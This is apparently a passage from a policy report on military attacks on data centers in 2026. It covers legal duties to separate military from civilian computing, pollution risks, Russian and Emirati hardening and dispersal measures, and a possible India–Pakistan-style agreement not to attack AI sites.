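A government that runs military software among civilian services must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt describe several ways to do this for data centers. Armed forces can avoid sites that serve civilians, as South Korea did by building its own defense data center. North Korea's 2017 attack on that center did not affect civilian services. If armed forces need a commercial provider, they can keep their work in separate buildings or in modular data centers like those Amazon sells to the Pentagon. If separation is impossible, they can at least stay out of centers that support hospitals and banks.

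Experts disagree on how far this duty goes. Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate military and civilian data centers, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt say states must do only what is practicable, taking military needs into account. Israel says commercial clouds give it capabilities that its own data centers cannot. UNIDIR thinks governments still have to clarify whether feasible precautions include full separation and how much of the work falls to companies.

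Separation puts a military at a disadvantage, because an enemy can find a few dedicated sites more easily than software spread among hundreds of commercial buildings. But hiding among civilians moves the risk to people who never agreed to it, and deliberately using civilians as a shield is illegal. The attacker is still bound by its own duties if the defender fails to separate.

Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to build data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war. The host government usually controls planning permission, while a foreign military that rents the computers controls the military work done on them. The UAE, for example, could keep a campus away from homes, but it would need American cooperation to learn whether the Pentagon was using it.

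### Pollution from a burning data center

The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British research group, points out that coverage of the 2026 attacks has focused on lost services and neglected pollution. Many data centers are near large populations, and little is known about which pollutants people nearby might breathe in.

A Korean news summary of the CEOBS analysis lists the main pollution risks. Generator fuel and lubricants can leak into soil and water, and their smoke contains carcinogens. Burning batteries release toxic gases and metals such as nickel, cobalt and lead, while cables and flame-retardant plastics can produce dioxins. Some fire-suppression chemicals form hydrogen fluoride, a highly corrosive gas, when heated. The summary adds that satellite images from 20 October showed extensive damage at Yandex's Sasovo site, but it gives no pollution measurements from there.

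Commanders have to count foreseeable harm to people's health and the environment when they judge proportionality. Additional Protocol I also bans attacks expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, though a single data center fire is unlikely to reach that threshold. CEOBS says researchers lack the basic data to estimate the risks. Air, soil and water samples from Sasovo or Kyiv would help, and would make it harder for a future attacker to claim it could not have foreseen the harm.

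### Lawful but unwise

The data centers that are easiest to justify attacking can also be the most dangerous to attack. For example, a Chinese site that handled both anti-ship targeting and nuclear warning data would probably qualify as a military objective and might serve few civilians. Commanders do not normally count possible enemy retaliation when they assess civilian harm, so an attack could pass the legal test and still lead to a catastrophe.

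Legal disputes add to the danger, because a government that believes its enemy has committed a war crime will find it harder to respond with restraint. The legal duty to verify targets could reduce the nuclear risk, because officers who investigate a building may discover, before they strike, that it helps warn of nuclear attack. That discovery would strengthen the legal case that the building is a military objective, so political leaders would have to take it off the target list because of the risk of nuclear war.

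## Bunkers, dispersal and agreements not to attack

The law did not prevent drone and missile attacks on data centers in 2026, so some of the countries that were hit have begun protecting their sites in other ways. Newspapers have reported Russia's new rules in detail, but most of the public information about the United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes from anonymous officials and executives.

### Russia's bunkers and its 10 percent reserve

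In October 2026, a task force at Russia's digital ministry sent recommendations to data center operators. They apply to planned, unfinished and working sites, whoever owns them. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* describes three classes of site. The highest class is strategic sites, whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The middle class supports regional or industry systems that could fail for four hours or more, and the lowest is corporate data centers whose loss would mainly hurt their owners. The ministry prefers bunkers or other underground structures for strategic sites, and the technology site iXBT reports that the other two classes may stay above ground.

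The classes depend partly on the length of an outage, so an operator could presumably move a site to a lower class by arranging quick failover to another site. That would often be cheaper than building underground.

The ministry also wants operators to make existing sites harder to see from the air and to strengthen server halls, cooling and power systems against blast. CNews reports that this work may take six months to a year and raise prices by 5 to 10 percent on top of inflation. The Insider reports that operators have begun installing anti-drone nets. Its late-October article on the recommendations described an attack on Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region as the latest, so Ukraine's campaign may have continued for a few days after the strike on VK.

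On 2 November, President Putin signed Decree No. 802, which gave private data center owners ten days to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity. They may keep using the reserved share, but they must hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission demands it. The commission limits the price. The decree exempts data centers that belong to state bodies.

Operators doubt that this will work. A representative of their trade association told Vedomosti, in *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026), that most commercial sites are full and that nobody has explained how owners should remove existing customers. Estimates of the reserve's size also differ. Andrei Medvedev, the owner of PSM, puts it at 90 to 100 megawatts, while Timofei Voronin of Moscow State University, who starts from a lower figure for the whole market, puts it at no more than 50. Voronin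 adds that installing, connecting and testing servers takes several days to several weeks, so an owner could meet the 24-hour deadline only by keeping machines running for the purpose. He doubts that the regulated price would cover the cost.

In practice, the decree may mostly let the government decide which customers lose service after an attack. The reserve is also exposed to the same drones. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex Ukraine, estimated that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in or around Moscow.

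Russia expects companies to pay for much of the protection. Putin said in September that businesses had to defend their own sites against Ukrainian attacks, according to 72news.ru's *Путин запланировал вручить премии за укрепление единства 4 ноября в Кремле* (2026). The government can also threaten owners who do too little, because a decree of 24 August lets it take over private companies if it considers this necessary to secure critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026).

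### The UAE spreads out its AI campus

The UAE had planned a single five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. In September, Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that the plan had changed, citing six people familiar with the project. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and underground buildings. The most sensitive data, including the military's, might be stored inside mountains.

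Iran has threatened the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, which would stay where it is, with some extra protection against air attack. The change would therefore protect later phases more than the chips due to come online this year.

G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. The new locations would all be within Iran's reach. A site in the mountains of the north and northeast would rely on rock for protection, but it would be nearer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is and would have less warning of an attack. Moving military data there would at least help the UAE separate it from civilian services, a precaution that Klonowska and Schmitt discuss.

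### What protection costs and what it leaves exposed

| Measure | Protects against | Main cost | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Drones and some missiles | More expensive and slower construction, few suitable places | Power, cooling and network links to the surface |
| Air defense | Drones, and missiles if interceptors are available | Nets and sensors for the owner, scarce interceptors for the state | Any site too unimportant to get interceptors |
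| Dispersal | Losing everything in one raid | Duplicate power supplies, staff and networks | Each individual site, and software they all share |
| Backups abroad | Attacks anywhere in the home country | Rent, and permission to export data | International cables and the host government's goodwill |
| Remote siting | Shorter-range weapons, and harm to neighbors | New power and fiber lines, staff who will move there | Long-range weapons, and the few lines that serve the site |

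Estimates of the cost of burial differ widely. Denis Patrikeyev, a Russian consultant, told CNews that a buried site might cost 30 to 40 percent more than a similar one above ground. At the ordinary Russian price of 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt, a 10-megawatt site would cost about 12 or 13 billion rubles above ground and 16 to 18 billion below. Mikhail Oseyevsky, president of the state-controlled telecommunications company Rostelecom, told Interfax on 1 December that an underground data center would cost as much as a "golden sarcophagus". He doubted that anyone would build one soon, and denied reports that Rostelecom was discussing one with the mining company Norilsk Nickel. The two men may have had different projects in mind, since adapting an old mine or Soviet bunker costs less than digging a new one.

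Burial is also unlikely to protect much AI compute in Russia. Artem Semenikhin, an independent expert quoted by CNews, expects demand for five to ten buried sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each by 2031. Their combined capacity would be 25 to 100 megawatts, at most a tenth of New Carlisle's. That is enough for important government databases but not for training the largest models. Oseyevsky told the news agency RIA Novosti that underground sites should hold state secrets and similarly sensitive data.

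Air defense is easier to add to a working site. Roman Chustuzian, a Russian investor quoted by the news site Sia.ru, said shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost, compared with a possible loss of 87 percent of its value. To use that comparison, an owner has to know how likely an attack is and how many drones the nets would stop. If the protection costs 10 percent and would prevent the whole loss, it pays for itself once the chance of attack exceeds about 11 percent, or 23 percent if it works only half the time. Interceptors against missiles cost far more, and a government that places them around a data center has to take them from somewhere else.

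Dispersal works well for ordinary cloud services. Oseyevsky expects Russian companies to build sites of perhaps 10 megawatts instead of 50, though still near big cities. Russia's digital ministry had already advised government agencies in August 2023 to spread their systems across distant data centers. Experts told Kommersant that this might raise the agencies' IT spending by up to 10 percent. Judging by Petrenko's estimate, the advice seems to have changed little.

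Splitting a one-gigawatt AI training cluster into a hundred 10-megawatt sites would make training harder, because the chips would have to exchange results over much slower links. The UAE's revised plan is therefore better suited to inference, unless each site is still large enough to train leading models.

Backups abroad helped Ukraine after 2022 and many of Amazon's customers in 2026. Russia's own laws make it harder for the country to use them. Decree No. 802 lets the government commission approve temporary use of foreign computing if the FSB, the security service, agrees, but Russians' personal data must still stay in Russia. An association of online retailers has asked for an exemption, lasting until March 2028 at the latest, for companies hit by attacks. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November that he would rather see Russian data centers move underground than abroad.

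Distance from the front protects data centers less as drones improve. Yandex's site in the Vladimir region is about 500 kilometers from Ukraine, and in November Ukrainian drones hit an oil pumping station about twice as far from the front. Ilya Seredyuk, governor of the Kemerovo region in Siberia, has offered depleted coal pits as sites. They are far enough away to be much safer, although they are open to attack from above. Oseyevsky dismissed a similar idea for the Arctic in 2021, telling TASS that staff would not move there, users would face long delays and the site would need powerful new fiber lines. The delays matter much less for training, which doesn't involve responding to users.

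American companies are already building in remote places for cheaper energy. The Modern War Institute article reports that 67 percent of planned American sites are in rural areas, and cites planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. Their remoteness puts fewer neighbors at risk, but they concentrate computing rather than disperse it, which makes each site more valuable to an attacker.

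### Why protection and deterrence by sabotage conflict

Burying and dispersing data centers makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so a state has less reason to attack a rival's AI project. It also gives the protected country less reason to strike first in a crisis.

But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on sabotage remaining worthwhile. If a developer knows that sabotage would fail, the threat gives it no reason to slow down or admit inspectors. The RAND researchers who want a more resilient AI industry and the proponents of MAIM therefore disagree about whether to harden data centers. They differ over which danger is greater, a war that begins with an attack on data centers or a superintelligence project that nobody can stop.

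One compromise would be to protect inference and leave the largest training clusters exposed. Armed forces could keep copies of finished models in bunkers, with enough chips to run them, so that they had no reason to fear a surprise attack on their planning software. A rival could still threaten the clusters that might produce a superintelligent model. This is probably the best available division, but it would be hard to maintain because the same chips can do both training and inference. A large enough inference reserve could become a training cluster if its chips had fast connections.

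Owners also have little reason to leave an expensive site undefended for the sake of strategic stability, and they cannot defend it against only one enemy. The UAE is considering interceptors because of Iran, but the interceptors would make the site harder for any other country to attack.

Building a bunker can be dangerous, because satellites can see the excavation and a rival might attack before the work is finished. Upgrading many sites a little at a time would give the rival a less obvious deadline for attacking than moving one well-known project underground.

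Hardening and hiding data centers also makes them more difficult to inspect. Russia recommends that operators make their sites less visible from above, and camouflage meant to confuse drones can also prevent satellite monitoring. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could ban such concealment because the United States and the Soviet Union were not bombing each other.

Bunkers can still be inspected, however. International inspectors visited Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow for more than a decade before American aircraft bombed it in June 2025. Burial does make outsiders rely on the owner to let them in. The bombing left inspectors knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium than before.

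### The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan

Hostile states can also agree not to attack certain sites. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistani officials feared that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1985, the two countries' leaders agreed verbally not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their governments signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, which took effect in January 1991.

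The agreement forbids each country to take part in or encourage, directly or indirectly, any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. They first did so in 1992 and made their 35th exchange in January 2026.

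The lists are secret, and no inspections verify them. In 1992 each country reportedly suspected that the other had left out an enrichment plant. Even so, the exchange has continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, the air strikes of 2019 and the fighting of May 2025. In the 2025 fighting, India hit several Pakistani air bases, and rumors spread that it had also hit a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. India denied this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation.

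Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site, but the agreement may not be the main reason. Both have had nuclear weapons for most of this period, and fallout from a damaged reactor could drift across the border. The agreement probably helps most by making clear which sites are off limits, so that pilots do not hit them by mistake and a government that hits one cannot claim ignorance.

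### Could a similar promise protect data centers?

Dual use need not prevent an agreement to protect data centers. The India-Pakistan agreement protects the Kahuta enrichment plant, which produced material for nuclear bombs, because it covers a whole category of sites whatever their purpose. The harder problem is that a government would be tempted to break its promise when the promise mattered most, because destroying a data center that finds targets might help an army win a battle the next week, unlike destroying an enrichment plant. A pledge that covered only large training clusters would be easier to keep.

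That version would also mostly solve the problem of having too many sites for a useful list. According to the Modern War Institute article, the world has more than 10,000 data centers, while Epoch AI's database of large AI sites has only 86. The two governments could set a power threshold and list every AI site above it. But either could then move targeting software into a listed site to protect the software, so they would need a rule against military use and some way to check compliance. India and Pakistan avoided this difficulty by protecting both military and civilian installations.

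A government can promise not to bomb a data center whoever owns it, so private ownership mainly complicates drawing up the list of protected sites. American companies announce many of their sites but keep others secret, as does the Pentagon. Russia's register of data centers is voluntary, so the Russian government might not be able to compile a complete list. The list would also give an attacker coordinates if the promise failed. That adds little risk for a campus visible in satellite images, but much more for a hidden one.

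Data centers abroad need a different arrangement. The 1988 agreement covers installations in the other country, but Stargate UAE is part of an American project on Emirati soil. A similar agreement between the United States and China would not protect it from Iran, and might not protect it from China unless the text mentioned sites in third countries.

A promise also has to benefit both sides. India and Pakistan each had valuable sites that the other could reach. Iran has few data centers to lose and gains influence from threatening those of its neighbors, so it has little reason to promise not to attack them. Russia and Ukraine were in a more balanced position in October, but they were already bombing each other's power stations. The United States and China are the most likely pair to make such a promise, because both have many large AI sites at home and neither has attacked the other's.

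An agreement not to attack data centers would be weakest against cyberattacks, because everyone can see a missile strike but a failed training run may have an innocent cause. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that deliberately damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and could include data centers. The norm has not ended such operations, partly because governments can deny carrying them out.

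No government is publicly known to have proposed a rule in 2026 specifically forbidding attacks on data centers. Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026) reports that a UN adviser called data centers the new front line and wanted Europe to build AI centers more slowly, which would not restrict attacks on them.

Michael Mazarr of RAND has proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want an understanding that neither country will fortify its largest clusters. The two promises are compatible in principle, since a country that trusted its rival not to attack would have less need for fortifications, but Mazarr's would remove the threat of attack that the other is meant to preserve. Washington and Beijing could discuss either in the AI dialogue they announced in September. American officials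 might be reluctant to accept Mazarr's proposal, because it would rule out the strikes on Chinese data centers that Jacob Stokes wants them to consider in an extreme case.
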